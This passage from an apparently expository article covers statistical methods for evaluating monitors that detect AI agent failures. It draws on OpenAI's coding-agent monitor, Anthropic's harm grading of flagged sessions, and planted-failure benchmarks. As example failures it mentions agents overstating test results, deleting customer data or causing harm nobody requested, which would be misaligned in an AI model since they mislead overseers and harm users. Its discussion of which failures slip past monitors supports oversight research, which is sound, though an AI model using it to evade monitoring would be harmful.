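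An interval removes most of that incentive, if the method can handle small counts. The usual formula adds and subtracts the same margin, which gave an upper limit of 107% for one legal search. Webber recommends simulation instead. The evaluator draws a plausible number of failures for the flagged group and another for the passed group, given what reviewers found in each, and calculates recall from the pair. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval, which was 45% to 93% for the same legal search. In Webber's simulated legal searches, the usual formula's 95% intervals contained the true recall 86% of the time, compared with 95% for his method.

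Another approach is to plant failures in known places. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) inserts rule violations into valid records of an agent's work and checks whether an auditor model reports them. Evaluators can plant as many rare failures as they want, but the resulting recall applies only to failures like the planted ones. Planting can also introduce unintended violations. One of the paper's edits accidentally broke a second rule, and the original answer key counted correct reports of it as errors.

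### Checking against independent reports

OpenAI used a different check, comparing its monitor's flags with the interactions that employees had independently reported. The monitor, which OpenAI described in March 2026, used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review employees' conversations with coding agents. It read each whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Higher-severity cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. OpenAI said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had reported, as well as others that nobody had reported.

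How much this shows depends on the number of reports. If a monitor catches each failure with probability r, it catches all of n reported failures with probability r^n. A monitor with a recall of 74% would catch 10 out of 10 about 5% of the time, so a perfect result on 10 reports suggests a recall above about 74%. A perfect result on 100 reports would raise that lower limit to about 97%.

These limits apply only if the failures that employees report are like the ones they don't. Employees are probably more likely to report conspicuous failures, which may also be the easiest for a monitor to catch. Suppose 200 of 1,000 failures are conspicuous, and a monitor catches all of those and 40% of the other 800. If employees report 100 failures, all of them conspicuous, the monitor will have flagged all 100, but its recall across the 1,000 failures will be only 52%.

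A monitor that flags every session would also pass this check, so a pass means little without the flag rate. The check is still worth running because it can reveal missed failures. If employees reported ten failures and the monitor had flagged only four of them, the developer would have six missed cases to study.

### Capture-recapture

When neither source finds everything, the overlap between them can provide an estimate of the total. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many of a second catch already have marks. For incident detectors, the first catch could be the monitor's confirmed flags and the second could be the failures that users report. If the two sources are independent, the share of user-reported failures that the monitor also found estimates the monitor's recall, and:

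total failures = (found by the monitor × reported by users) / found by both

Independence is a strong assumption, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 failures, half are blatant and half are subtle, and both the monitor and the users find the blatant ones more easily.

| | Failures | Monitor finds | Users report | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 500 | 450 | 90 | 81 |
| Subtle | 500 | 150 | 10 | 3 |
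| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 100 | 84 |

Applying the formula to the totals gives an estimated recall of 84% and about 714 failures (600 × 100 / 84), but the monitor's true recall is 60% and there are 1,000 failures. Applying it to each type separately correctly gives 500 of each, but the estimate for subtle failures depends on only three that both sources found. An evaluator would also need to know which features make a failure hard to find.

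Results from real model reviewers show a similar bias. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two model reviews looked for 150 known errors. Together they found 85, including 35 that both found, so their individual counts add up to 120. Capture-recapture multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, which gives the highest estimate if each review found 60 errors. It would therefore estimate at most 103 errors (60 × 60 / 35), implying that the pair had found at least 83% of the errors, when they had found 57%.

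Detectors with a common origin overlap even more. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared two detectors of AI-written text from the same developer on a standard test set. The newer one caught 96% of the texts that the older one had identified, but only 64% of those that the older one had missed. An evaluator who estimated the newer detector's recall from the older one's finds would therefore have got 96%, which is too high. Detectors that work differently can also make related errors. Advani found a moderate correlation (0.41) between the scores of his word-based classifier and those of a judge model, although each caught some false successes that the other missed.

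Capture-recapture is therefore most useful as a warning that recall is low. When both sources easily find the same failures, the estimate is higher than the true recall, so an estimate of 50% is a cause for concern, while an estimate of 95% is only weak evidence that recall is high. If the two sources specialise in different failures, their overlap will be too small and the method can underestimate recall.

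Evaluators can find out which of two detectors has the higher recall without knowing the total number of failures. If both run on the same sessions and reviewers read every session that either one flags, the ratio of their true positives equals the ratio of their recalls, because both recalls have the same denominator. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* compared three tests this way. It also reported absolute recall, on the assumption that almost no woman who tested negative on all three would have the disease. A team whose agents fail in 70% of sessions could not assume that failures were so rare among the sessions its detectors did not flag.

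### Errors in the reference labels

All of these methods treat the reviewers' verdicts as the truth. Suppose that the reference labels for the invented table of 1,000 sessions come from a grader, human or model, that misses 10% of failures and wrongly marks 20% of sound sessions as failures. A perfect detector, which flags exactly the 700 failed sessions, would get these results:

| | Grader says failure | Grader says sound | Total |
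|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector flags it | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Perfect detector passes it | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

A perfect detector's recall would appear to be 91% (630 of 690) and its false positive rate 23% (70 of 310), for a Peirce skill score of 0.69 instead of 1. If another detector's errors are unrelated to the grader's, these labels would reduce its score by the same proportion, so the original detector's score would fall from 0.19 to 0.13. The size of this reduction depends on the base rate, even though the Peirce score does not. At a base rate of 5%, most of the sessions this grader marked as failures would be sound, and a perfect detector would score only about 0.18.

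If the detector and the grader make the same mistakes, the score can instead be too high. In the extreme case, a detector that graded itself would score 1. Showing reviewers the detector's verdict can also raise the score, though less. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which would have biased the human labels towards that verdict.

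Medical reference tests can also miss cases. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a paper on AI screening of chest X-rays for tuberculosis, cites a study in which the routine sputum test detected only 7 of 23 cases among people living with a patient. More than 30% of those with a high AI score and a negative first sputum test later proved to have the disease. Scoring the AI system against the routine test alone would have counted those correct flags as false alarms.

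Changing the grader can also change the base rate. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written clinical notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. In another study, the same judge model gave an error rate of 35.2% under one set of criteria and 9.1% under another.

### Human agreement and consensus labels

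A common way to improve human labels is to have two people label each case separately and then settle their disagreements. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of this kind. The tracker uses a language model to classify public reports of AI incidents, including by severity. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified 10 incidents, using the same instructions as the model and only the evidence in the reports. They then discussed their differences and agreed on one label for each rating.

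Before that discussion, the human reviewers' agreement was modest. MIT's weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU AI Act. MIT then compared eight language models' classifications with the consensus labels. After changes to the prompt for the EU risk levels, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the consensus labels at least as closely as the human reviewers had agreed with each other in all five types of classification.

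The result is promising, but it doesn't show that the model is as accurate as a human expert. Suppose two reviewers are each right about 80% of the time on yes-or-no cases and make independent errors. They will agree on 68% of cases. If their consensus is always right, a model that is also right 80% of the time will agree with it on 80% of cases, and so appear to beat the human baseline by 12 points. MIT also revised the prompt using the same 10 incidents on which it reported the improvement. It describes the study as a pilot, notes that a single incident can change some scores by 10 points, and plans a larger study with incidents held back for checking.

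Kappa can be low even when reviewers usually agree. If two reviewers agree on 90% of sessions and each marks half of them as failures, their kappa is 0.80. If they still agree on 90% but each marks nine in ten as failures, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, and kappa drops to 0.44. The lower kappa reflects a real problem, since at least one reviewer called 15% of the sessions sound, but both did so for only a third of those. When failures are common, the evaluator should report how often reviewers agree on sound sessions, along with kappa and the overall agreement.

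### Correcting a rate for the grader's errors

If the evaluator knows how often a grader makes each kind of error, the true failure rate follows from the share of sessions that it marks as failures. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction for medical screening in 1978:

true rate = (marked rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

The grader in the example marks 69% of sessions as failures, has a recall of 90% and has a false positive rate of 20%. The corrected failure rate is (0.69 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 70%. The correction is small only because the grader's two kinds of error almost cancel out at this base rate. If the agent improved and failed in only 5% of sessions, the grader would still mark 23.5% of sessions as failures.

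Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to model judges. They estimate the judge's error rates from a set of human-labelled answers, and their confidence interval accounts for chance variation in both that set and the test set. They also suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, to decide whether the remaining labels should go mainly to correct or to incorrect answers.

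The denominator of the formula is Youden's J, so the correction magnifies any error in the inputs when the judge is weak. Suppose people have labelled 700 failures and 300 sound sessions, and the number of unlabelled sessions is very large. The corrected rate would be 70% ± 3 points with the grader above, but 70% ± 13 points with the original detector, whose J is 0.19. If the 1,000 labelled sessions were a random sample of the same traffic, counting the failures in them would also give 70% ± 3 points, so neither judge would improve on the labels alone. The correction is more useful when the mix of labelled cases was chosen deliberately or the labelled set comes from an earlier period.

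Small labelled sets can produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the judge's error rates for one catalogue of films was based on just three labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had more labels for estimating the error rates of its classifier, which looked for similar comments in different reviews of the same scientific paper. The classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To calculate intervals, the researchers resampled whole papers instead of single pairs, which accounts for similarities among pairs from the same paper. An evaluator of agents could resample whole users or tasks for the same reason.

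Reusing a judge's error rates for a different model is riskier. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges on answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. In one biology comparison, using the same error rates for both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong one. In simulations with a J of 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting both with the same error rates was less accurate than not correcting at all.

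Fiedler had better results with PPI++, which needs human labels for each model. It starts with the rate in a model's labelled answers and adjusts it according to how the judge's verdicts differ between the labelled and unlabelled answers. It gives a weak judge little weight, so the estimate stays close to what the human labels alone would give.

The same formula can correct the recall estimate from the 500 flags and 500 passes. If the reviewers miss 10% of failures and wrongly mark 2% of sound sessions as failures, the corrected share of failures is 89% among the flags and 3.4% among the passes, and recall rises from 80% to 87%. If they wrongly mark 5% of sound sessions instead, those mistakes alone could account for all 25 failures they reported among the passes, and the corrected recall would be 100%. A second reviewer should therefore check those 25 sessions, which takes little time. The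 second reviewer should also check a random sample of the other 475 passes for failures that the first reviewer missed.

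## Keeping minor failures from hiding serious ones

The recall estimates so far count every failure equally, so a session in which the agent overstated its test results counts as much as one in which it deleted a customer's data. Suppose that 20 of the 700 failures in the invented table are serious and that the detector catches 8 of them.

| | Failures | Flagged | Recall | Expected from flagging 80% at random |
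|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 680 | 592 | 87% | 544 |
| Serious | 20 | 8 | 40% | 16 |
| All | 700 | 600 | 86% | 560 |

Overall recall is still 86%. It would be 87% if the detector caught all 20 serious failures and 85% if it caught none, so a reader couldn't use the pooled figure to tell these cases apart. If failures occurred in the same ratio as OpenAI's flags for GPT-6 Astra, about 217 minor to one serious, missing every serious failure would lower overall recall by less than half a percentage point. Readers can therefore learn little about the worst cases from pooled results, such as those OpenAI published for its GPT-5 deception monitor.

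The detector's 800 flagged sessions contain 8 serious failures (1%), and its 200 passed sessions contain 12 (6%). Flagging 800 sessions at random would catch 8 or fewer of the 20 serious failures only about once in 10,000 tries, so bad luck doesn't explain the result. The detector might, for example, respond mainly to exaggerated closing messages, which agents that do serious damage may not write. A reviewer looking for serious failures would find them faster by reading the passed sessions than the flagged ones.

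Recall for each severity grade needs a baseline, just as pooled recall does. Sound sessions have no severity grade, so the false positive rate of 67% applies to both grades. The Peirce skill score is 0.20 for minor failures and −0.27 for serious ones.

*trajectory-judge* (2026) shows that recall by type can mislead without this comparison. The benchmark plants faults in clean agent runs and compares a judge's verdicts on each faulty run and its clean original. A judge that saw only the outcome flagged 84% of "loud" faults, which spoiled the result, and 45% of "silent" ones, which didn't. But it also flagged many of the clean originals. In matched pairs, its flag rate was 39 points higher on loud faults than on their originals, and only 5 points higher on silent ones. Four types of fault left the agent's reply unchanged, so the judge had no way to detect them. Its recall on those types still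 ranged from 34% to 76%.

### Grading severity before scoring

Graders have to rate each failure by the harm it did or could have done, without seeing whether the detector flagged it. If they know that the detector missed a failure, they may be tempted to call it minor.

A scale is easier to apply if each grade corresponds to a response. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, adapted four levels from MIL-STD-882E, a system safety standard used in defence:

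| Level | Effect of the failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Compromises the whole process | Stop automated processing and escalate |
| Critical | Produces materially wrong results or misses significant findings | A person reviews the results before anyone relies on them |
| Marginal | Produces degraded but usable results | Check samples periodically |
| Negligible | Has almost no effect | Handle automatically or defer |

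Two graders who disagree about whether a failure is critical can then ask whether they would let anyone use the result without checking it.

Each failure should get its own severity grade, rather than the grade of the monitor that found it. Boston and colleagues gave each monitor a fixed grade, which applied to all of its findings. Their monitors produced 10,453 findings in 220 runs of an audit system, and 243 of those findings were graded critical. One monitor produced 220 of the critical findings, one in every run, because the simulator had counted hidden macOS files as documents that the system should have processed.

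Boston and colleagues disclose this, and report that sending only critical findings to people would cut the number to review by a factor of 43, or 445 without the faulty count. But a shorter queue is useful only if it contains the serious failures, and the test gives no evidence that it did. They planted an error in 100 of the runs, but the monitors responded to those runs as they did to clean ones.

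Grading mistakes matter most when serious failures are rare. Suppose a grader wrongly marks 2% of the 680 minor failures in the invented table as serious. That adds about 14 cases to the 20 real ones, and the detector will have caught about 12 of the 14. Its apparent recall on serious failures would rise from 40% to 59% (20 of 34). A second person should therefore check every case marked serious and a sample of the rest.

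The team should also set the boundary between grades before scoring. If it later reclassified as serious five borderline failures that the detector had caught, recall on serious failures would rise from 40% (8 of 20) to 52% (13 of 25).

### How many serious cases are needed

With 8 of 20 serious failures caught, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 22% to 61%. For minor failures, with 592 of 680 caught, it runs from 84% to 89%. The interval for serious failures is wide but informative, because even its upper end is below the 80% that random flagging would catch. An interval this wide would be much less useful for showing that a detector is good. The table gives the interval for a detector that catches 80% of the serious failures in its test set. It also gives the number of randomly chosen sessions a team would have to label to find enough serious failures for that test set, if 2% of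 sessions contain one.

| Serious failures | Caught | 95% interval for recall | Sessions to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% | 500 |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% | 1,000 |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% | 2,500 |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 5,000 |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% | 20,000 |

About 50 serious failures are enough for a rough estimate of recall, and 100 are enough to distinguish a recall of 80% from one of 65%. If labelling thousands of sessions is too expensive, the team can plant serious failures or sample suspicious sessions more heavily. Results from planted failures have limits, and heavier sampling of suspicious sessions has to be corrected with weights.

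A team can also decide in advance how many cases it needs to draw a conclusion. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a study of self-improving agents that miss their own failures, set a minimum of 20 failures for some of its tests. One test produced only 15, with a miss rate of 27% and an interval from 0 to 53%, so the study recorded the result as undetermined. It did the same for a test with nine failures and no misses, which seems right because detecting all nine is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 28%.

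### When a detector is worth using

Whether a team should use the detector depends on the loss from a missed failure relative to the loss from a review, as well as on recall by grade. Let the loss be 1 for a review and c for a missed failure. Assume for now that c is the same for all failures and that a reviewer who opens a failed session always prevents the harm.

| Option | Reviews | Missed failures | Total cost |
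|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Review what the detector flags | 800 | 100 | 800 + 100c |
| Review nothing | 0 | 700 | 700c |

If a missed failure costs c times as much as a review, the detector is cheaper than reviewing everything when 800 + 100c is less than 1,000, so c must be under 2. It is cheaper than reviewing nothing when 800 + 100c is less than 700c, so c must be over 1.33. The team should use the detector only if c is between 1.33 and 2.

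Reading only the flagged sessions makes sense when c is between about 1.33 and 2. Below 1.33 (1 divided by the precision of 75%), the flagged sessions aren't worth reading, and above 2 (1 divided by the 50% failure rate among passed sessions), the passed sessions are worth reading too. For random flagging, both limits are 1.43, so no value of c would justify it.

The detector's range is so narrow that a small change in review time can move a team from one side of it to the other. If a miss added only the 13 minutes or so that Yang and colleagues measured for resolving an unfaithful report, c would be about 2.6 for a team that needs five minutes per review and about 1.3 for one that needs ten. The first team should then review everything, and the second should review nothing.

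Costs can also settle the choice between this detector and its rival with 200 misses and 100 false alarms. The rival costs 600 + 200c, so it is worth using when c is between 1.2 and 2, and it is cheaper than the original throughout that range. The original is cheaper than the rival only when c is above 2, where reviewing everything is cheaper still. F1 nevertheless ranks the original higher. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) reports the opposite error in a cancer example, where a test with fewer false positives scored higher on F1 even though missing a cancer is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

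Using one average cost for all failures can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a missed minor failure costs 1 and a missed serious one costs 22. The average over the 700 failures is 1.6, which is within the detector's range. At that average, the detector appears to cost 960, compared with 1,000 for reviewing everything and 1,120 for reviewing nothing. But the detector misses 88 minor failures and 12 of the 20 serious ones, so its actual cost is 800 + 88 + 264, or 1,152, the highest of the three options.

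### Net benefit and normalised expected cost

Doctors make the same comparison when they decide whether a test should determine who gets treatment. Vickers and Elkin, in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), start from the threshold probability, t, which is the lowest chance of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. From it they derive a score called net benefit:

net benefit = p × recall − (1 − p) × false positive rate × t / (1 − t)

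The last factor is the number of hits that one false alarm cancels out. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. The threshold is 10%, so the doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

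An agent session is worth reviewing if its chance of failure multiplied by c is greater than 1, so the threshold is 1/c. The two standard baselines are "treat all", which flags everything, and "treat none", which always has a net benefit of 0. In the table, all failures again count equally.

| Threshold | c | Flag everything | Invented detector | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.67 | 0.58 | Flag everything |
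| 50% | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Tie |
| 60% | 1.67 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Detector |
| 75% | 1.33 | −0.20 | 0 | Detector or nothing |
| 90% | 1.11 | −2.00 | −1.20 | Flag nothing |

A net benefit of 0.30 is equivalent to finding 30 failures per 100 sessions with no false alarms. When the normal practice is to review everything, Vickers and colleagues recommend expressing the gain as interventions avoided. At a threshold of 60%, using the detector is equivalent to avoiding 33 unnecessary reviews per 1,000 sessions without missing any failures.

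A net benefit of 0.58 looks healthy until the reader sees the 0.67 for flagging everything. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, prefers a score with the trivial rule built in. Her normalised expected cost divides the detector's average cost by that of the best rule that always makes the same decision. A value above 1 means that the team would be better off discarding the detector and using the trivial rule. With correct decisions counted as free, a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs c − 1, because a review would have been needed anyway:

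normalised expected cost = (false alarms + (c − 1) × misses) / (the smaller of sound sessions and (c − 1) × failures)

When c is 10, the invented detector's normalised expected cost is (200 + 900) / 300, or about 3.7, so it is clearly worse than flagging everything. Subtracting the normalised cost from 1 gives a skill score with the best trivial rule as the reference.

Ferrer's method also allows a separate cost for each class, which suits severity grades. If a missed minor failure costs 1 and a missed serious one costs 22, the average cost is 1.6. Applying that average to every missed failure gives the detector a normalised expected cost of 0.87, so it appears slightly useful. Scoring the two grades separately gives 1.51, which means the detector is not useful at these costs.

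### When people disagree about costs

The obvious objection is that nobody knows c. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast radiotherapy, traces the idea behind net benefit to Peirce, who weighed the profit from a correct warning against the loss from a false one. It warns that profit and loss are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. For AI agents, the people affected may also disagree about the value of c. A customer whose data an agent deleted will probably consider a miss more serious than the team that pays the reviewers does.

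Evaluators who don't choose how to weigh misses against false alarms still assume a weighting. Accuracy treats the two as equally bad, which in the invented example means setting c to 2. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. Vickers and colleagues add that if nobody can say whether a 40% risk is high or low, nobody can use the prediction to make a decision.

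The practical answer is to report results over a plausible range of costs. Vickers and colleagues plot their prostate example only up to a threshold of 20%, since they think it would be unreasonable to demand a higher risk before doing a biopsy. Flores and colleagues average the excess cost over such a range, which gives a single score. A table is longer, but people who disagree can each find the row closest to their own view:

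| Cost of a missed minor failure | Cost of a missed serious failure | Review nothing | Use the detector | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 540 | 964 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 2,340 | 2,044 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 22 | 1,120 | 1,152 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 1,120 | 992 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 3,020 | 2,132 | 1,000 |

The detector is the best option in only one of the five rows, where it saves 8 reviews in 1,000. People can reach a decision without agreeing on exact figures. If they consider a missed serious failure worse than doing about 17 reviews, reviewing everything is better than using this detector, however bad they consider a minor failure.

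### Choosing what to review with a limited budget

Few teams have time to review everything. If a team can read only 100 of the 1,000 sessions and a detector flags 800, the team must still choose which 100 of those to read. It needs a ranking, so it can start with the most important sessions and stop when it runs out of time.

Two measures describe a ranking at a fixed budget of k reviews. Precision among the top k is the share of those k sessions that contain a failure. Recall at k is the share of all failures that are among them. Suppose that one detector ranks the invented sessions by their chance of any failure, and another also takes the likely harm into account:

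| First 100 sessions | Random order | Ranked by chance of failure | Ranked by likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 70 | 95 | 80 |
| Precision among the top 100 | 70% | 95% | 80% |
| Recall at 100 | 10% | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| Serious failures | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Recall at 100, serious failures | 10% | 15% | 60% |

Even a perfect ranking could find only 100 of the 700 failures, a recall of 14.3%, so overall recall can hardly distinguish the two detectors. Flores and colleagues show that precision, recall and net benefit rank detectors in the same order when the budget and costs are fixed. That holds only if every failure has the same value. In the example, ranking by likely harm finds nine more serious failures and 24 fewer minor ones, so this ranking is better if a serious failure is worth more than about 2.7 minor ones.

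Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) faced the same limit in *Risk Is Not Review Value*. They tested ways of choosing 144 of 720 answers to review. Since 360 of the answers were wrong, any method would leave at least 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed. Ranking by the estimated chance of error left 60.5%, and a ranking that also considered impact and ease of repair left 60.0%. But the second ranking selected about 102 errors that a simple rule could correct from the available evidence, compared with 43 for the first.

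But the second queue did worse on a measure that weighted the remaining errors by severity. It covered 93% of the wrong numbers, which were easy to fix and had the lowest impact, but none of the answers that overstated the scope of the evidence, which had twice the impact and were hard to fix. The errors were artificial, and Park and colleagues chose the impact and repair values themselves, so the size of the effect may differ in real reviews. A team that ranks by ease of repair should still check which serious failures end up at the bottom of the queue.

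Ranking answers by uncertainty can similarly miss errors that a model makes with confidence. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested methods for choosing which of a model's answers to financial questions a person should check. When 20% of answers could be checked, methods that estimated uncertainty from the model's output caught 7% to 25% of these errors, while random selection would have caught 20%. Methods that used the model's internal states caught 26% to 40%.

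Ranking can help more when errors are rare. *EviSearch* (2026), a system that extracts clinical trial results into tables, sends a reviewer the entries on which its agents disagree. This queue contains 15.6% of the entries and 40% of the errors. Recall here is limited by the ranking rather than the size of the queue, because only about 8% of entries are wrong and a perfect queue of the same size could have contained every error.

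Serious agent failures are usually in this second situation, which is a good reason to look for them with a separate detector or threshold. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that their activation detector, set to wrongly flag 10% of successful runs, would have a precision of 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did. They recommend using it to rank runs for review. A detector built for serious failures with the same error rates, which imply a recall of about 63%, would flag about 111 of the invented sessions and find 13 of the 20 serious failures. Nearly nine in ten of its flags would be wrong, but the original detector finds only 8 of the serious failures and requires 800 reviews.

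### Anthropic's regrading of flagged sessions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a comparison by severity from real use. In manual mode, users approve the agent's actions, rather than the auto mode classifier. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

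The first scale measured harm. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that Anthropic could separate harm the user had requested from harm the agent had caused on its own initiative. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

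Grading by severity keeps the many trivial flags from counting as harm, but those flags are still in the denominator. The published percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often serious harm occurs in each mode. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, and the pipeline flags 100 in manual mode and 300 in auto mode. The percentages would imply about six seriously harmful sessions in manual mode and seven in auto mode. Auto mode would look safer only because it had produced more minor flags.

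The comparison reverses if the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as sessions in the other mode. This is possible. Anthropic says auto mode lets the agent work longer without interruption, and a longer session has more chances to trigger a flag. If the flag rates are similar, auto mode does have fewer flagged serious harms per session. Even then, the pipeline could miss more serious harm in one mode than in the other. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different tasks and habits.

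Anthropic's conclusion is more plausible because its separate experiment with paid testers also favoured auto mode and didn't depend on flagged sessions. To compare the rates of serious harm in real use, Anthropic would need the total number of sessions in each mode and a graded random sample of the sessions that its pipeline did not flag.

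## Scoring predicted probabilities and failure rates

Some detectors give a probability instead of a yes or no. For example, a judge model might report a 90% chance that a session contains a failure. Developers also forecast rates, such as that a new model will misstate its work in 250 of every 100,000 replies. An evaluator can score these numbers without first turning them into flags, but still needs to compare the scores with those of a forecast made without reading any sessions or replies.

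### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score, from a 1950 paper by G. W. Brier, is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. The outcome is 1 if the session contains a failure and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast that a session has a 0.9 probability of failure adds a squared error of 0.01 if the session failed and 0.81 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

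The logarithmic score is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability assigned to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the same forecast of 0.9 adds 0.11 if the session failed and 2.30 if it was sound. A single wrong forecast of exactly 0 or 1 makes the score infinite, so the penalty for false certainty is much more severe.

At the invented table's base rate of 70%, a forecaster who says 0.7 every time gets 0.09 for each of the 700 failures and 0.49 for each of the 300 sound sessions, an average of 0.21. That is the score to beat. For any base rate p, the equivalent figure is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and only 0.02 at 2%. The Brier skill score builds in the comparison:

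Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score / reference Brier score)

The invented detector can also give probabilities. Failures occur in 75% of the sessions it flags and 50% of those it passes. The table compares three constant forecasts with three ways of turning the detector's flags and passes into probabilities.

| Forecast | Brier score | Brier skill score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.61 |
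| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.69 |
| Always 1 | 0.30 | −0.43 | Infinite |
| Detector: 0.75 if flagged, 0.5 if passed | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Detector: 0.95 if flagged, 0.05 if passed | 0.27 | −0.30 | 0.93 |
| Detector: 1 if flagged, 0 if passed | 0.30 | −0.43 | Infinite |

At its best, the detector improves on the constant forecast's Brier score by 5%. This figure is smaller than the detector's Matthews correlation of 0.22 only because the Brier score squares errors (0.22² is about 0.05).

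Pooling groups with different base rates can exaggerate skill on the Brier skill score, as it can on yes-or-no scores, and Hamill and Juras warn about both. The reference forecast should therefore use each group's own base rate.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual failure rates, and it discriminates if it tends to give failed sessions higher probabilities than sound ones. A forecaster that always gives 0.7 when the base rate is 70% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all.

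The three versions of the detector discriminate equally well, because they all rank the flagged sessions above the passed ones. *A Generic Forecast Verification Framework for Administrative Purposes* (Mason and Weigel, 2009) recommends a score that measures only discrimination. For probability forecasts, this score equals AUROC. The detector scores 60% whether it outputs 0.75 or 0.95, compared with 50% for random guessing. The score is easy to explain to the public, but it can't show that a detector is overconfident.

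The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert) describes a simple way to separate them. The evaluator replaces each forecast with the actual failure rate among sessions that received that forecast, then recalculates the score. For the detector that outputs 0.95 and 0.05, this lowers the Brier score from 0.27 to 0.20, so poor calibration added 0.07 to the original score. Discrimination accounts for the improvement from the constant forecast's 0.21 to 0.20.

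A team can fix poor calibration by relabelling the detector's outputs with failure rates, preferably from separate data, but this can't add discrimination. The judge that Naagarajan and Streif tested on customer-service runs scored every run either 100 or 0, and it had both poor calibration and poor discrimination. Its Brier score was 0.13, worse than the 0.09 it would have got by always forecasting the base rate of 90%.

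### Why honest scores can't treat all unskilled forecasts alike

A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected result by reporting what they believe. The Brier and logarithmic scores are proper, but the average absolute difference between forecast and outcome isn't, even though it seems just as natural. A forecaster who believes that a session has a 70% chance of failure expects an absolute error of 0.42 from saying 0.7, but only 0.30 from saying 1. Tuning a judge to this score would therefore push its probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

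Equitability, which matters for yes-or-no scores, requires all constant forecasts to have the same expected score. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) showed in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that this conflicts with propriety, which requires a score to reward honest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster knows only that 70% of sessions fail. A proper score must rate a constant forecast of 0.7 above a constant 0.5, but an equitable score must rate them equally. The proof covers any score that averages a separate result for each forecast. Jolliffe and Stephenson suspect, but did not prove, that skill scores have the same conflict.

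For probability forecasts, Jolliffe and Stephenson consider propriety more important than equitability, which they find largely irrelevant. The drawback of giving up equitability is that unskilled forecasts can get different scores. Forecasts drawn at random between 0 and 1 have an expected Brier score of 0.33. Always saying 0.5 has a skill score of 0.25 relative to those forecasts, but −0.19 relative to always saying 0.7. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring a forecaster to beat the best unskilled forecast. For the Brier and logarithmic scores, that forecast is a constant probability, so the Brier score to beat in the invented table is 0.21, from always saying 0.7.

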